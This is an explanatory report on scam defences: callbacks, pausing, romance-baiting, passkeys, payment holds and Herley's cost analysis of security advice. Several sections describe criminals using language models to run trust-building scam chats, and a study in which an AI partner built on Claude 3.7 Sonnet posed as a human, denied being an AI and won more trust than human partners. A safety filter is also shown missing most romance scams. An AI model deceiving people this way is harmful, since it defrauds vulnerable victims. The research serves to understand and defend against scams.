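The case for hanging up and calling back is strong for people who do it, but how many do is unknown. If 40 percent of targets called a number they already held and one criminal in 1,000 controlled the line, callbacks would stop just under 40 percent of the scams. Persuading another ten targets in 100 to call would then stop about ten more scams in 100, whereas eliminating every hijacked line would stop almost none.

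Banks could fill part of the gap at little cost by asking every customer who reports a scam whether they tried to check the request, where the number came from and who answered.

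## Does slowing down protect people from scams that build trust over weeks?

People have to stop and think before they call back, and official campaigns teach that pause as a defense in itself. WTOP's *FBI wants you to 'Take A Beat'* (2024) reports that the FBI launched its "Take a Beat" campaign in August 2024. The podcast page for the FBI's *Fighting Fraud* tells people to resist pressure, pause and assess the situation. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) tells people to walk away from offers that leave no time to read the details or get advice.

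Slowing down is suited to stopping scams that invent a sudden emergency. A fraudster who claims that someone has just broken into the target's bank account needs the money before the target makes the one phone call that can expose the lie. In CBS News' *FBI launches "Take a Beat" campaign to stop holiday scams*, FBI Supervisory Special Agent Zacharia Baldwin suggests checking whether you have an account with that bank, then asking the caller for a callback number. That number still has to match the one on a card or statement.

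Some survey evidence suggests that time pressure contributes to losses. In *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organization. Among those who had engaged with the scammer, people who lost money agreed more strongly that they had been under time pressure, though they may have remembered more pressure because they had a loss to explain. The survey provides little evidence about slower scams, because the most common scams in the sample were fake technical support, bogus tax demands and phishing, and less than 2 percent of the sample were victims of investment fraud.

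### When the scammer is in no hurry

Investment fraud accounts for most of the recorded AI-related losses, and many of these scams start with a friendship or romance. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) describes how "romance-baiting" works. Criminals message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or skeptical. They chat with the rest for weeks or months, posing as a prosperous friend or partner. A senior scammer then steers the victim to a fake investment platform that shows impressive profits.

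Relatives' accounts suggest that these scams put little time pressure on victims. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, used language models to label 13,082 Reddit posts about scams targeting older people. The table shows how often the posts described urgency and persistent contact. For posts that recorded the older person's reaction, it also shows how often that person rejected a warning or stayed involved.

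| Type of scam | Urgency | Persistent contact | Rejected a warning or stayed involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4% | 73% | 91% (1,391 of 1,534) |
| Investment | 9% | 40% | 86% (645 of 747) |
| Posing as an authority or organization | 29% | 12% | 31% (209 of 664) |

Urgency appeared in 53 percent of posts about scammers posing as family members. This figure, like those for other types of scam, depends on what relatives noticed and wrote down, and families whose warnings worked have less reason to ask strangers for help. The differences between types of scam are therefore more reliable than the percentages.

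Software also struggles to detect scams in friendly conversations. Gressel's team ran Meta's Llama Guard 3, a safety filter, on simulated scam conversations written by a language model. It flagged 97.6 percent of the tax scams, which used urgent and threatening language, but only 2 percent of the romance-baiting conversations, and it flagged those for the wrong reasons. The romance-baiting conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, so they contained little that a filter or a careful reader could object to.

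A pause also helps less in these scams because the victim has nobody independent to call. A mother who hangs up on a scammer posing as her daughter can phone her real daughter, but a man in love with an invented woman has only the scammer's number. Unlike a bank's hold on a payment, his own pause leaves the scammer free to keep talking to him.

*Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes Simon, who looked for company online after his wife of 43 years died. He met "Emily" almost immediately, and although he had months to think, she took $800,000 from him over that time. The FBI reports that 78 percent of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud it notified in 2025 didn't know they were being scammed.

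A scammer has every reason to keep in touch, so weeks of contact are poor evidence of sincerity, even though they feel like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of scammers would still message a promising target daily after a month, and only 60 percent of sincere strangers would. If the target first put the chance of a scam at 20 percent, a month of daily messages should raise it to 27 percent, but most people would become more trusting.

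Scammers usually add urgency at the end. Gressel and colleagues describe senior scammers pressing victims to make larger investments before they miss out, and the FBI says that scammers demand invented taxes and fees from victims who try to withdraw their money. Slowing down at that point can still save any money the victim has left, but by then it means doubting someone they trust.

### What AI adds to a long conversation

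Gressel's team interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of whom had been trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust. That work is typing, often from a script, so a language model can do much of it.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 into 2025 said that scammers used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, to translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and French, and to draft replies from a victim's whole chat history. The last use helps a scammer remember details from weeks ago, such as a sick sister or a job interview, even after a different worker takes over. Some groups were also testing software that let one worker answer several victims at once. None reported an operation that AI ran from start to finish, because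 trafficked workers still cost less than the software.

Kinetz (2026), in *Four days to make victims fall in love*, interviewed Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers took to a scam center in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, using software built on American AI models. That is nearly 1,700 people a day, so most of them probably got little more than an opening message. A victim who waited a few days before trusting him would not have disrupted his schedule.

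### A week with an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win trust by itself. They recruited 36 people from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, and 22 of the other 32 remained after dropouts. The volunteers believed they were joining a study of online relationships and would chat with two people, but one was software running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

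For seven days, participants exchanged WhatsApp texts with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. The software waited before replying, added small typos, summarized each day's chat so it could refer to it later, and sent a message if the participant went quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

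| Measure | AI partner compared with human partner |
|---|---|
| Overall trust | Higher (p = 0.007) |
| Emotional trust | Higher (p = 0.004) |
| Feeling of connection | Higher (p = 0.020) |
| Reliability | Higher, but could be chance (p = 0.076) |
| Trust in the online setting | Higher, but could be chance (p = 0.085) |
| Installed the app | 46% against 18% |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two partners were equally trusted. The trust result is fairly strong for such a small group, but the app result is weaker. About ten of the 22 people installed the AI's app and about four installed the human's. Because the same people received both requests, the strength of the app result depends on how many installed both. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3 percent of the time.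 If none of them did, it would do so about 18 percent of the time.

The requests also differed. The human suggested a puzzle app, while the AI suggested a productivity app that it had mentioned two days earlier as a friend's project. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful.

Participants sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI. The paper describes this as nearly twice as many as the human partner received, but those shares imply 2.3 to 4 times as many. Part of the AI's advantage therefore probably came from being more available and more eager to talk. A criminal would benefit from that too, but it doesn't show that the AI's individual messages were more persuasive.

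The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the study can't show that AI beats experienced scammers. Both partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, which gave participants a reason to trust them that they wouldn't have with a stranger online. In one place the paper attributes the ten withdrawals to reasons unconnected with the study, and in another to lack of time or interest. If people who found the chats dull left, those who stayed were easier to win over. Installing an app is a much smaller step than investing savings, so the 46 percent figure doesn't predict how many people would lose money.

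After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result may also mean that people can spot an AI when someone raises the possibility and they have a human to compare it with. During the week, one participant asked a partner whether they were an AI and believed the denial.

The researchers suggest testing online partners with tasks that AI does badly, such as certain counting problems. But in the operations they describe, a human worker is usually at the keyboard and would pass the test.

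### Longer talks, video calls and test withdrawals

Several rules of thumb involve more than pausing. *Scam definitions* (2026), a financial firm's brochure, tells people dating online to take things slowly, ask plenty of questions and note inconsistencies. The questions may catch a careless scammer, but long conversations give victims more reasons to excuse what they notice. In Gressel's experiment, the AI forgot a participant's name and at another point introduced itself again, and people accepted its excuses, such as being forgetful that day.

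*When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit of explaining problems away in interviews with 24 victims of online romance scams in Iran. Suspicion grew gradually, and some victims stayed even after they recognized the deception. When victims asked for photos, identity documents or video calls, scammers often responded with excuses or fabricated evidence that restored the victims' belief for a time. One woman threatened to leave unless the man sent a photo, and he vanished for 19 days.

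The study interviewed only victims, so it leaves out people who asked for proof, got a poor answer and left in the first week. Asking for proof may therefore work better than these accounts suggest. A refusal is useful information, but a photo or document proves little.

Video calls have the same weakness. Live video fakes can defeat a visual check, and Gressel's insiders described face-swapped "verification" calls as routine. They also described using stand-ins for brief calls, so the face on the screen may be real. It is harder for a worker locked in a compound abroad to meet in person, and repeated excuses for not meeting were a common warning sign in Iran, especially when the scammer wanted money. But some scammers there wanted sex, so agreeing to meet did not prove good intentions.

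A successful small test withdrawal is weak evidence that a platform is honest, though it seems more objective because it involves real money. Gressel and colleagues report that fake platforms often allow real withdrawals early on to build confidence. As an invented example, suppose a platform has a 50 percent chance of being fake, and that 98 percent of honest platforms and 80 percent of fake ones pay out a small withdrawal. A successful withdrawal then lowers the chance that the platform is fake only to 45 percent, while a failed one raises it to 91 percent.

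Returning $500 to a victim who tests the scheme pays for itself if it makes the victim just one percentage point more likely to invest $50,000. A payout can also weaken a relative's doubts. Wang and colleagues quote a poster on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba who distrusted an investment scheme until a mother-in-law reported withdrawing her entire 100,000 yuan within ten months.

### Telling someone else

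Consulting another person brings in someone who hasn't spent weeks becoming attached to the scammer. In the survey by DeLiema and colleagues, people who engaged with a scammer were more likely to lose money if they didn't discuss the offer with anyone, whether by choice or because they had no one to ask. Some of that difference may be because people who already have doubts are more likely to mention them.

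Individual cases show that talking to someone else can stop a scam. In *International Students and Scams* (2025), one student phoned a sister to borrow a credit card for a payment, and the sister recognized the fraud. In the Iranian interviews, friends, relatives and therapists confirmed victims' doubts, investigated the scammers and helped victims leave.

DeLiema and colleagues also found that 51 percent of people avoided a loss when a company or agency, such as a bank, stepped in. That figure is not evidence of a benefit by itself, because by the survey's own figures about 57 percent of everyone who engaged avoided a loss. The comparison may be unfair to bank staff, though, since they generally intervene when someone is about to pay.

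Late warnings had limited effect in the Reddit posts. Relatives detected the scam in 74 percent of posts, though relatives also wrote many of them. Yet the victim resisted or carried on in nine out of ten romance posts that recorded a reaction. One woman told her child that even if the man was a scammer, he talked kindly to her. For someone in that position, heeding a warning means giving up a companion as well as an investment.

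It therefore makes sense to tell someone early, when a new online friend starts writing every day and before money comes up, though none of these studies tested that timing. Shame makes it harder to tell someone at every stage. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) reports that Simon was too ashamed to tell most of his family, and that friends and relatives ridiculed many of the nearly five dozen victims in its investigation.

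It also matters whom the victim consults. Scammers introduce victims to groups of supposed fellow investors. In one account on Tieba, a family spent a day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, but she changed her mind again after a phone call from the great-aunt who had introduced the seller. The person consulted should have no stake in the scheme and no connection to the online friend.

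The strongest sign that outsiders can interrupt a long scam comes from the FBI's Operation Level Up, which finds victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and tells them they are being scammed. The FBI estimates that its notifications saved victims $225.9 million in 2025, about $60,000 each. The estimate depends on what victims would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe, and the published figures don't show how many ignored the warning. Criminals also pose as the FBI, so people who get such a call need to verify it with a callback too.

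### Refusing the investment itself

A stricter rule is to refuse any investment proposed by someone met online, no matter how long the contact has lasted. It doesn't require the victim to judge whether the other person is sincere or human. No experiment has tested it, but the reasoning is strong because romance-baiting can't reach its last stage unless the victim invests in something the scammer recommends. The FBI attributes $7.2 billion of 2025 losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, much of which begins with contact through texts, social media or dating apps.

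The rule places little burden on honest people. Anyone who becomes interested in investing can find a licensed firm independently, without using any link, app or adviser the online friend supplied. KOAA's *Crypto balances skyrocketed, but cashing out was impossible* reports that the FBI tells people to confirm a firm is properly licensed or registered.

People have to apply the rule to more than outright proposals. One victim told Gressel's team about refusing a man's offers to help make money because they seemed risky. He praised the victim's caution, apologized, and then asked for help managing his own account, leaving the victim to decide how much to invest. He also talked about moving to the same city and building a life together, and the victim gradually gave in. A rule that covered any account or platform the man introduced would have ruled out helping with his account as well as accepting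 his earlier offers.

The rule doesn't cover a partner who asks for a gift, a loan or money for a medical emergency. The brochure's advice never to send money to someone you haven't met in person fits those requests better. Neither rule stops a scheme that a trusted relative recommends in good faith.

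## Which technical protections hold when a person is fooled?

Some people will believe the caller, forget the safe word and never ring back, so a protection that helps them has to work without their judgment. Two research teams that measured how often people slip up recommend such protections. Czybik and colleagues call for technical safeguards that limit the impact of human error. Grant Ho of the University of Chicago, in an article published by the university, urges businesses to invest in "defenses like multifactor authentication and automated phishing detection."

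Detection works before anyone reads the message, although the filter at Braunschweig flagged only one email in 3,949 from a sender on its approved list. Multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, still works after someone has clicked. But a deceived person can give away some kinds of proof as easily as a password.

### Four ways to log in

When a bank customer believes a caller posing as the bank's fraud team, or lands on a perfect copy of the bank's website, what the criminal gains depends on how the customer logs in.

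| Login method | On a fake call | On a fake website | If the criminal has only a leaked password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The customer reads it out | The customer types it in | The criminal gets in |
| Password and one-time code | The customer reads out both | The site passes both to the real bank | The criminal still needs the code |
| Password and approval prompt | The customer taps "approve" when told to | The customer approves a login the site has started | The criminal still needs an approval |
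| Passkey only | The customer has nothing to read out | The browser finds no passkey for that address | The account has no password to leak |

To get around a one-time code, the criminal enters the stolen password on the bank's real website, and the bank texts the customer a code. The caller then asks for it, perhaps "to cancel the suspicious login." The text is genuine and arrives just when the caller predicted, which makes the story more believable. A fake website can do this without a conversation by passing whatever the customer types to the real site while the code is still valid.

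NIST explains that a code typed by hand isn't tied to a particular login session, so an impostor can use it in another one. Its rules require services to accept each code only once, and clock-based codes must change at least every two minutes. These limits stop a thief who finds the code an hour later, but not one who uses it immediately. NIST also classifies codes sent over the phone network as "restricted". Services that follow its guidelines must offer users an alternative to these codes, explain the risks and plan for when they are no longer acceptable.

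Approval prompts replace the code with a notification asking whether the customer is trying to log in. The customer taps "yes" because the caller has promised that this will block a theft, or because it is the tenth prompt that evening. Many services now make the customer enter a number shown on the login screen. That prevents careless approvals, since the customer can't see the criminal's screen, but a caller can read the number to the customer.

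NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) calls two-step verification codes "inherently phishable," whether they come by text, by email or from an app. Where passkeys aren't available, the British government's Stop! Think Fraud campaign still describes a strong password with two-step verification as "a resilient defence." Both can be true, because a second check stops a criminal who bought leaked passwords and never contacts their owners, but does much less against one who talks to the owner.

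AI matters here because talking to the account owner used to take a person's time. The automated caller that Group-IB found in Mexico could hold 30 conversations at once by default. Software like that doesn't break one-time codes, but it could let attackers ask ordinary customers for them with little human effort.

Criminals can already rent the website version of the attack. Tycoon2FA, a service that appeared in August 2023, uses relay techniques against login checks that are not phishing-resistant, according to Microsoft. Microsoft linked an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month to it in the second half of 2025. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that the figure fell to 1.2 million in June 2026, after a Microsoft-led operation against the service in March. These counts cover only what Microsoft detected. Even the 2025 average was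 only about 0.6 percent of the phishing emails Microsoft detected in a typical month of spring 2026, so disrupting the service left most phishing in place.

### How a passkey works

When a customer creates a passkey, their device generates two mathematically linked numbers, called keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays on the device or in an encrypted backup that the customer's devices share.

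At each login, the website sends a fresh random number called a challenge. The customer unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses the private key to calculate a signature for that challenge. The website checks the signature with the public key. Anyone who steals the website's database gets only public keys, which can't produce signatures.

With passkeys, the browser ties each login to the web address it is connected to. *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) gives the example of a fake site at g00gle.com, with zeros in place of the letter o. A tired reader may miss the difference, but the browser compares the addresses exactly and finds no passkey for the fake one. The criminal can't get around this by passing on a real login challenge from Google, because the device won't sign it for the wrong address.

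Under NIST's definition, a phishing-resistant login method must protect the secret "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant," so it doesn't matter how the person reached the fake site. Hand-tailored emails got far more clicks than generic ones at Braunschweig, but a lookalike page would collect no usable logins if every recipient could log in only with a passkey.

NIST gives a higher rating to a design that ties the login to the individual encrypted connection. The difference matters if an attacker fraudulently obtains the certificate browsers use to verify a website's name, which takes more than deceiving a customer. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews known and new attacks and concludes that successful ones "require substantial effort and resources" and that the claim of phishing resistance largely holds.

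### Ways around a passkey

Most criminals will target an account's weaker login methods rather than its passkey. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that major services mainly offer passkeys in addition to passwords and older second checks. A fake page can say that passkeys aren't working today and ask for the password and a code. Adding a passkey therefore doesn't make an account harder to phish while its owner can still log in with a weaker method.

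Account recovery is often that weakest method. *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns* (2026), a guide for software designers, lists removing the need for credential recovery among the benefits of passkeys, but it also warns that a passkey disappears with a lost or broken device. People who lose their only passkey need another way to get into their accounts, and criminals can falsely claim to have lost a phone. A help desk that resets accounts for convincing callers can undo the protection for a whole company.

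Synchronizing passkeys between devices makes such losses rarer, but it also makes the passkeys depend on the security of an Apple, Google or similar account. NIST treats synchronized keys as inherently easier to copy, and its highest level of assurance requires keys that can't leave their hardware, such as those on a USB security key. An ordinary customer is probably more likely to lose a phone than to have a sync account broken into. An administrator who controls a company's network has more reason to use a hardware key and keep a spare.

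Two other attacks target logins that involve a second device, and both leave the passkey working as designed. Some services let people log in on a television by entering a short code on their phone. In device code phishing, a criminal starts such a login on their own machine and persuades the target to enter the code. The target goes to the genuine website and may use a genuine passkey, and the criminal's machine is then logged in. People can also use a passkey on their phone to log in on a nearby computer, but NIST requires a short-range wireless link between the two, which a criminal in another country can't supply. Television codes have no such distance check, so the user has to refuse any code that someone else supplies.

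The other method, called ClickFix, shows the user a fake error or security check and instructs them to fix it by running a command. The command installs malicious software, which can steal the file that keeps a browser logged in. Because the theft happens after login, a strong login method does not prevent it. Microsoft reports that attackers now use ClickFix heavily and have adopted device code phishing. In the takeaways from its *Digital Defense Report 2026*, it also says that ClickFix-style deception remains effective (Microsoft, 2026).

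Both methods require the target to follow instructions, so phone calls are useful to attackers. Microsoft reports that weekly malicious calls through Teams, its workplace chat and calling program, were nearly ten times as frequent in April to June 2026 as in mid-2025. Attackers on Teams most often pose as technical support. A growing share of the calls go unanswered or end quickly, so attempts have probably grown faster than successful deceptions. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the callers used AI.

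### How many people use passkeys

The FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its online survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75 percent had enabled at least one (*The State of Passkeys 2026*, 2026). The share of logins that use them is much lower. FIDO Alliance (2025) collected records from nine large companies, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports on a count by Dashlane, which sells a password manager, of its own customers' logins from July 2025 to June 2026.

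| What the figure counts | Share | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed adults with at least one passkey | 75% | FIDO Alliance |
| Accounts at nine large companies that could have a passkey | 93% | FIDO Alliance |
| Accounts at those companies that do have one | 36% | FIDO Alliance |
| Sign-ins at those companies that use one | 26% | FIDO Alliance |
| Google logins by Dashlane customers | 28% | Dashlane |
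| PayPal logins by Dashlane customers | 18% | Dashlane |
| eBay logins by Dashlane customers | 8% | Dashlane |

People who pay for a password manager probably care more about security than most, so the Dashlane figures may be too high for the general public. None of the figures measures how many accounts accept only a passkey, and those accounts matter most for phishing. That number is probably far smaller, because few services make people give up their passwords. Muncaster mentions one that will, Yahoo Japan, whose owner has set a deadline of spring 2027.

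Many services don't offer passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry scanned the 100,000 most popular websites and found support on 11.3 percent of those they could examine. Among 847 banking and financial sites, the share was 36.8 percent. Three-quarters of the sites they counted as supporting passkeys have a "Sign in with Google" button, which passes the login to Google, and some of these have no passkey system of their own. The 11.3 percent figure understates progress in one respect, because many websites have no login to protect. In June 2026, SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* reported that one in four major apps and services still lacked them, including Netflix and Spotify.

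Lack of knowledge is not the main obstacle to passkey use among security professionals. A survey by Yubico and Okta, which both sell login products, found that 87 percent of security professionals know about passkeys but 43 percent still log in to work with passwords (Pogorelec, 2026, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*). Governments can reach more people by adding passkeys to logins that citizens already use. In September 2026, Britain began offering passkeys to more than 23 million users of GOV.UK One Login (Jadhav, 2026, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*).

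### Stopping a payment the customer has approved

In an authorized payment scam, the real customer logs in on their own phone and sends the money. A passkey correctly confirms that the customer is present. The remaining protections depend on the bank or the phone recognizing the scam.

A payee check compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. Large British banks introduced it in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It is most useful against redirected invoices. In the FBI's Missouri case, it would probably have shown the home buyer that the account didn't belong to the title company.

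A caller can prepare the customer for a name-mismatch warning by saying that the "safe account" is in a colleague's name. In an investment scam, the criminal can supply the account holder's real name, and the check will report a match. This may falsely reassure the victim, because a match confirms only that the name is right.

Warning screens have a similar weakness, since scammers can tell their targets to expect them. Specific wording may help, as it seemed to in the experiment with the automated caller. By analogy, "Has someone told you that your money is at risk and must be moved?" should work better than "Beware of fraud." But that experiment concerned passwords and phone numbers, so banks would need to test the wording on payments.

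Delaying a payment helps even when the customer ignores the warning, because it gives them time to discover the lie. Since October 2024, British banks, which must also reimburse many victims, have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Three days is ample for a mother to find out that her daughter is safe, but short for someone who has spent months in love with an invented partner. Singapore went further in 2025 with a law that lets police order banks to restrict the accounts of people who refuse to believe they are being scammed. This protects victims whom warnings don't persuade, but it overrides an adult's decision about their own money.

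Holding payments also delays legitimate ones. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a day, 100 of them scams. If its software flags 60 percent of the scams and only 0.1 percent of legitimate transfers, it will hold 60 scams and about 1,000 legitimate payments, so only one held payment in 18 is a scam. The bank does better by checking only large transfers to new payees. If there are 20,000 of those a day, including 80 of the scams, the software will hold 48 scams. Even if it wrongly flags 1 percent of the legitimate transfers in this group, it will hold only about 200 of them, and roughly one held payment in five will be a scam. The bank misses the 20 scams outside the group, but its staff have about 250 customers to call instead of 1,060.

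The fall in British impersonation losses is encouraging, but it is unclear how much each measure contributed, because banks changed their name checks, warnings, holds and detection software over the same few years and there was no comparison group of customers without them.

Phones can warn people earlier, during the call. Besides labeling suspicious numbers, some now analyze the conversation. Google's Scam Detection, for example, runs on Pixel phones and alerts the user if a caller's requests fit a known scam pattern. Google says the feature doesn't run on calls with saved contacts. This keeps software from monitoring conversations with family, but it also means the feature won't detect a scammer who clones a daughter's voice and spoofs her saved number.

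Scam detection on phones will probably catch threats better than feigned friendship, as the safety filter did when Gressel's team tested it on simulated text conversations. If a tool wrongly flags 1 percent of honest calls, someone who takes three honest calls a day from unsaved numbers would get about 11 false alerts a year, and may be ignoring them by the time a criminal calls.

### Limiting the damage at work

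Phishing or other social engineering started 28 percent of the breaches that Microsoft's incident response team investigated. Known flaws in websites and similar systems started 18 percent, and exposed remote-access services started 12 percent. These cases were serious enough for an organization to call in Microsoft, so they don't represent all attacks, but they suggest that employers should plan for intruders who already have an employee's account, however they got it.

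The first step is to restrict what each account can reach. If all 1,000 employees of a company can open its customer database, any stolen account exposes it. If only the 40 who need it have access, the chance of exposure is 4 percent with one randomly stolen account and about 18 percent with five. But attackers don't choose at random, and AI tools that gather job titles from the web can help them find the 40. Narrow access therefore works best when the people with the most valuable access also have the strongest logins.

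Microsoft's 2026 takeaways list passkeys alongside "tiered administration," in which the staff who run a company's systems do that work from separate accounts that they don't use for email or everyday browsing. An administrator who falls for a phishing email then loses an ordinary account instead of control of the network. Separated networks apply the same idea to machines, so an intruder on a receptionist's computer shouldn't be able to connect to the payroll server, which the receptionist never needs to use.

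Employers can also block some of the actions a deceived employee might be told to take. Most office staff never need to run commands or use a code to log in on a television, so the company can turn off both abilities for them. This removes the ClickFix and device code routes for most people without teaching them about either one. Developers and technicians need exceptions, which criminals will look for.

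Some frauds ask the employee only for a reply. Microsoft's analysis describes a campaign on June 1, 2026, in which one sender reached more than 67,000 people at over 42,000 organizations in less than three hours. In some emails, the sender posed as a sales executive and asked for a list of customers with unpaid bills. In others, the sender posed as the chief executive or president and asked the payroll department to send that executive's salary to a new account. The emails had no links or attachments, and they passed the technical checks on the sender's domain because the criminals had set up the domain correctly. Microsoft attributes the scale to scripts that filled in names and addresses, and doesn't mention AI.

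A payroll system could block a fraudulent emailed request to change an employee's bank details if only the employee could make the change, after logging in personally. A clerk who fully believed the email would still be unable to change a colleague's details. A passkey or link scanner would not stop such a request if it involved no fake login page or malicious link.

A fast response limits the damage from attacks that get past other protections, and quick detection helped Co-op keep ransomware out. Employees can raise the first alarm, but only if they report their own mistakes promptly, and punishing them for clicking gives them a reason to wait. The security team then has to end the account's open sessions as well as change the password, because a criminal who stole a logged-in session may otherwise keep using it.

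## Who bears the cost when these practices fail?

When a customer reads a code out to a fake bank employee, or an accounts clerk skips a callback, the loss may fall on the victim, an employer, an insurer or a bank, depending on the country and on details such as who sent the payment. Everyone who follows security practices also spends time guarding against attacks that rarely come.

A security practice is unfair to users if they lack the information, skill or time to follow it, someone else could prevent the harm more cheaply, and the users still pay when it fails. The second condition comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that the law should usually place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider" because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

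| What the practice requires | Can an ordinary person do it? | Who else could prevent the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize a cloned voice | Rarely | The phone company or bank, sometimes |
| Phone a relative on a saved number | Usually, if they can get away from the caller | Almost nobody |
| Keep a one-time code from a convincing caller | Often not | The service, by replacing codes with passkeys |
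| Notice that a supplier's new account belongs to a stranger | Not from the email | The banks, which know the account holder's name |
| Notice that an account exists to collect scam money | No | The bank that opened it |

It is fair to expect most people to phone a relative, because the call takes two minutes and nobody else knows the right number, but it is not fair to expect them to recognize a cloned voice. The table also shows why it matters who pays. The bank that holds a criminal's account can see strangers' money arrive and leave within minutes, but it has little financial reason to act if the victim bears the whole loss.

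### What everyone's time is worth

Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are usually being rational. He compares the time everyone spends following the advice with what the few who fall for the attacks lose.

Herley put phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year. Across 180 million online adults, that is 33 cents each, or under three minutes of work at the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Advice that takes longer than that each year costs more than it could save, even if it stops all phishing. If every online adult spent one minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses, at twice the minimum wage, the rate Herley used for his national totals.

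Victims also lose time cleaning up. If 0.37 percent of users fall for phishing each year and each victim spends ten hours sorting it out, the average is 2.2 minutes per user per year. Spending a minute a day on checking would take 164 times as long.

Under Herley's general rule, advice is worthwhile only if it costs each person less than Δp × H, where Δp is how much it lowers the yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to each victim. Advisers tend to check only that Δp is above zero. They also describe the worst case, while users respond to the average one.

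Herley wrote that most of the advice is beneficial and warned readers not to treat the paper as encouragement to ignore it. He wanted advisers to find out how often each attack succeeds, retire advice that no longer helps, rank the rest and direct it at the people most at risk. Platt (2011), in *When Security Doesn't Make Sense*, agreed and blamed professionals who give instructions they should know people won't follow. Herley remained cautious in *A fresh perspective on internet security* (2011), saying that strong passwords have benefits and costs and that it is unclear which are greater.

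One objection to Herley's average is that it hides how concentrated the harm is. Most people lose nothing to phishing and a few lose their savings, which hurts them far more than losing 33 cents would hurt each of millions of people. Buying home insurance is sensible even though it costs more than the average household gets back. It may likewise be reasonable to spend more time on precautions than Herley's average would justify.

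The calculation also leaves out harm to others. An employee who gives away a password exposes colleagues and customers, and a criminal who takes over someone's messaging account can use it to deceive their friends.

The most important change since 2009 is in who bears the losses. Herley found that banks absorbed almost all of them, but many of today's victims send the money themselves and may get nothing back. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2025. Spread over 250 million adults, that is about $84 each, worth just under six hours a year of their time at Herley's $14.50 an hour. A minute a day of precautions would therefore roughly break even if it stopped every internet crime, which no practice does. A practice that prevented a tenth of the losses would justify about 35 minutes a year, enough for a few phone calls but not for studying every email.

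Family safe words do poorly on this test. The FBI recorded just over $5 million in losses to distress calls, or about two cents per adult, which would justify five seconds of each adult's time a year. Even if true losses were seven times as high, they would justify only about 35 seconds. The best arguments for a safe word are that families agree on it once and use it for years, and that it can spare a parent hours of terror, which loss figures don't include. Calling back does better because it takes no time until someone asks for money.

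Some security professionals have begun to retire old advice, as Herley called for. *An Open Letter* (2025), which current and former security chiefs released on November 24, lists advice they consider outdated for ordinary people and small businesses. CyberScoop reports that the organizer, Bob Lord, gathered more than 80 signatures. The signers want to drop warnings about public Wi-Fi. They say large-scale attacks through it are now exceedingly rare because modern products encrypt their traffic. They would also drop warnings about scanning QR codes and charging from public USB ports, and the advice to delete cookies regularly. They would keep recommending multifactor authentication, password managers and prompt updates.

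The letter frees up people's attention but offers little guidance on scams. Its organizers deliberately limit their guidance to account and device security, according to The Hacklore Newsletter. None of the advice that CyberScoop lists as outdated concerns how to judge a message or a caller, so people still have no comparable list for cues such as spelling mistakes or odd-sounding voices.

### Tests, discipline and insurance at work

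Employers pay for their staff's time, so they could do Herley's calculation more easily than households can. If each of the 19,789 employees in the UC San Diego Health trial spent half a minute on each simulated phishing email, one mailing would take 165 hours of paid time. Training prevented roughly 340 clicks per mailing, so the hospital would use about 29 minutes of staff time per prevented click, not counting the training itself. A half-hour annual course would add about 9,900 hours a year.

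Phishing tests can also damage employees' trust in their employer. In December 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent its staff an email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 employees responded, and the company then told them that they had failed a phishing test and had to retake security training. GoDaddy later apologized. Criminals could send the same email, but when an employer sends it, employees may find it harder to trust the next genuine message from their payroll department.

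The choice of test email matters more when employers discipline people who fail. In the hospital trial, disciplining everyone who clicked would have punished about 360 people after the easiest email and 6,100 after the most tempting one, although the staff were the same. Over eight months, it would have punished most of the workforce. This policy would also fall hardest on people whose jobs require them to open messages from strangers.

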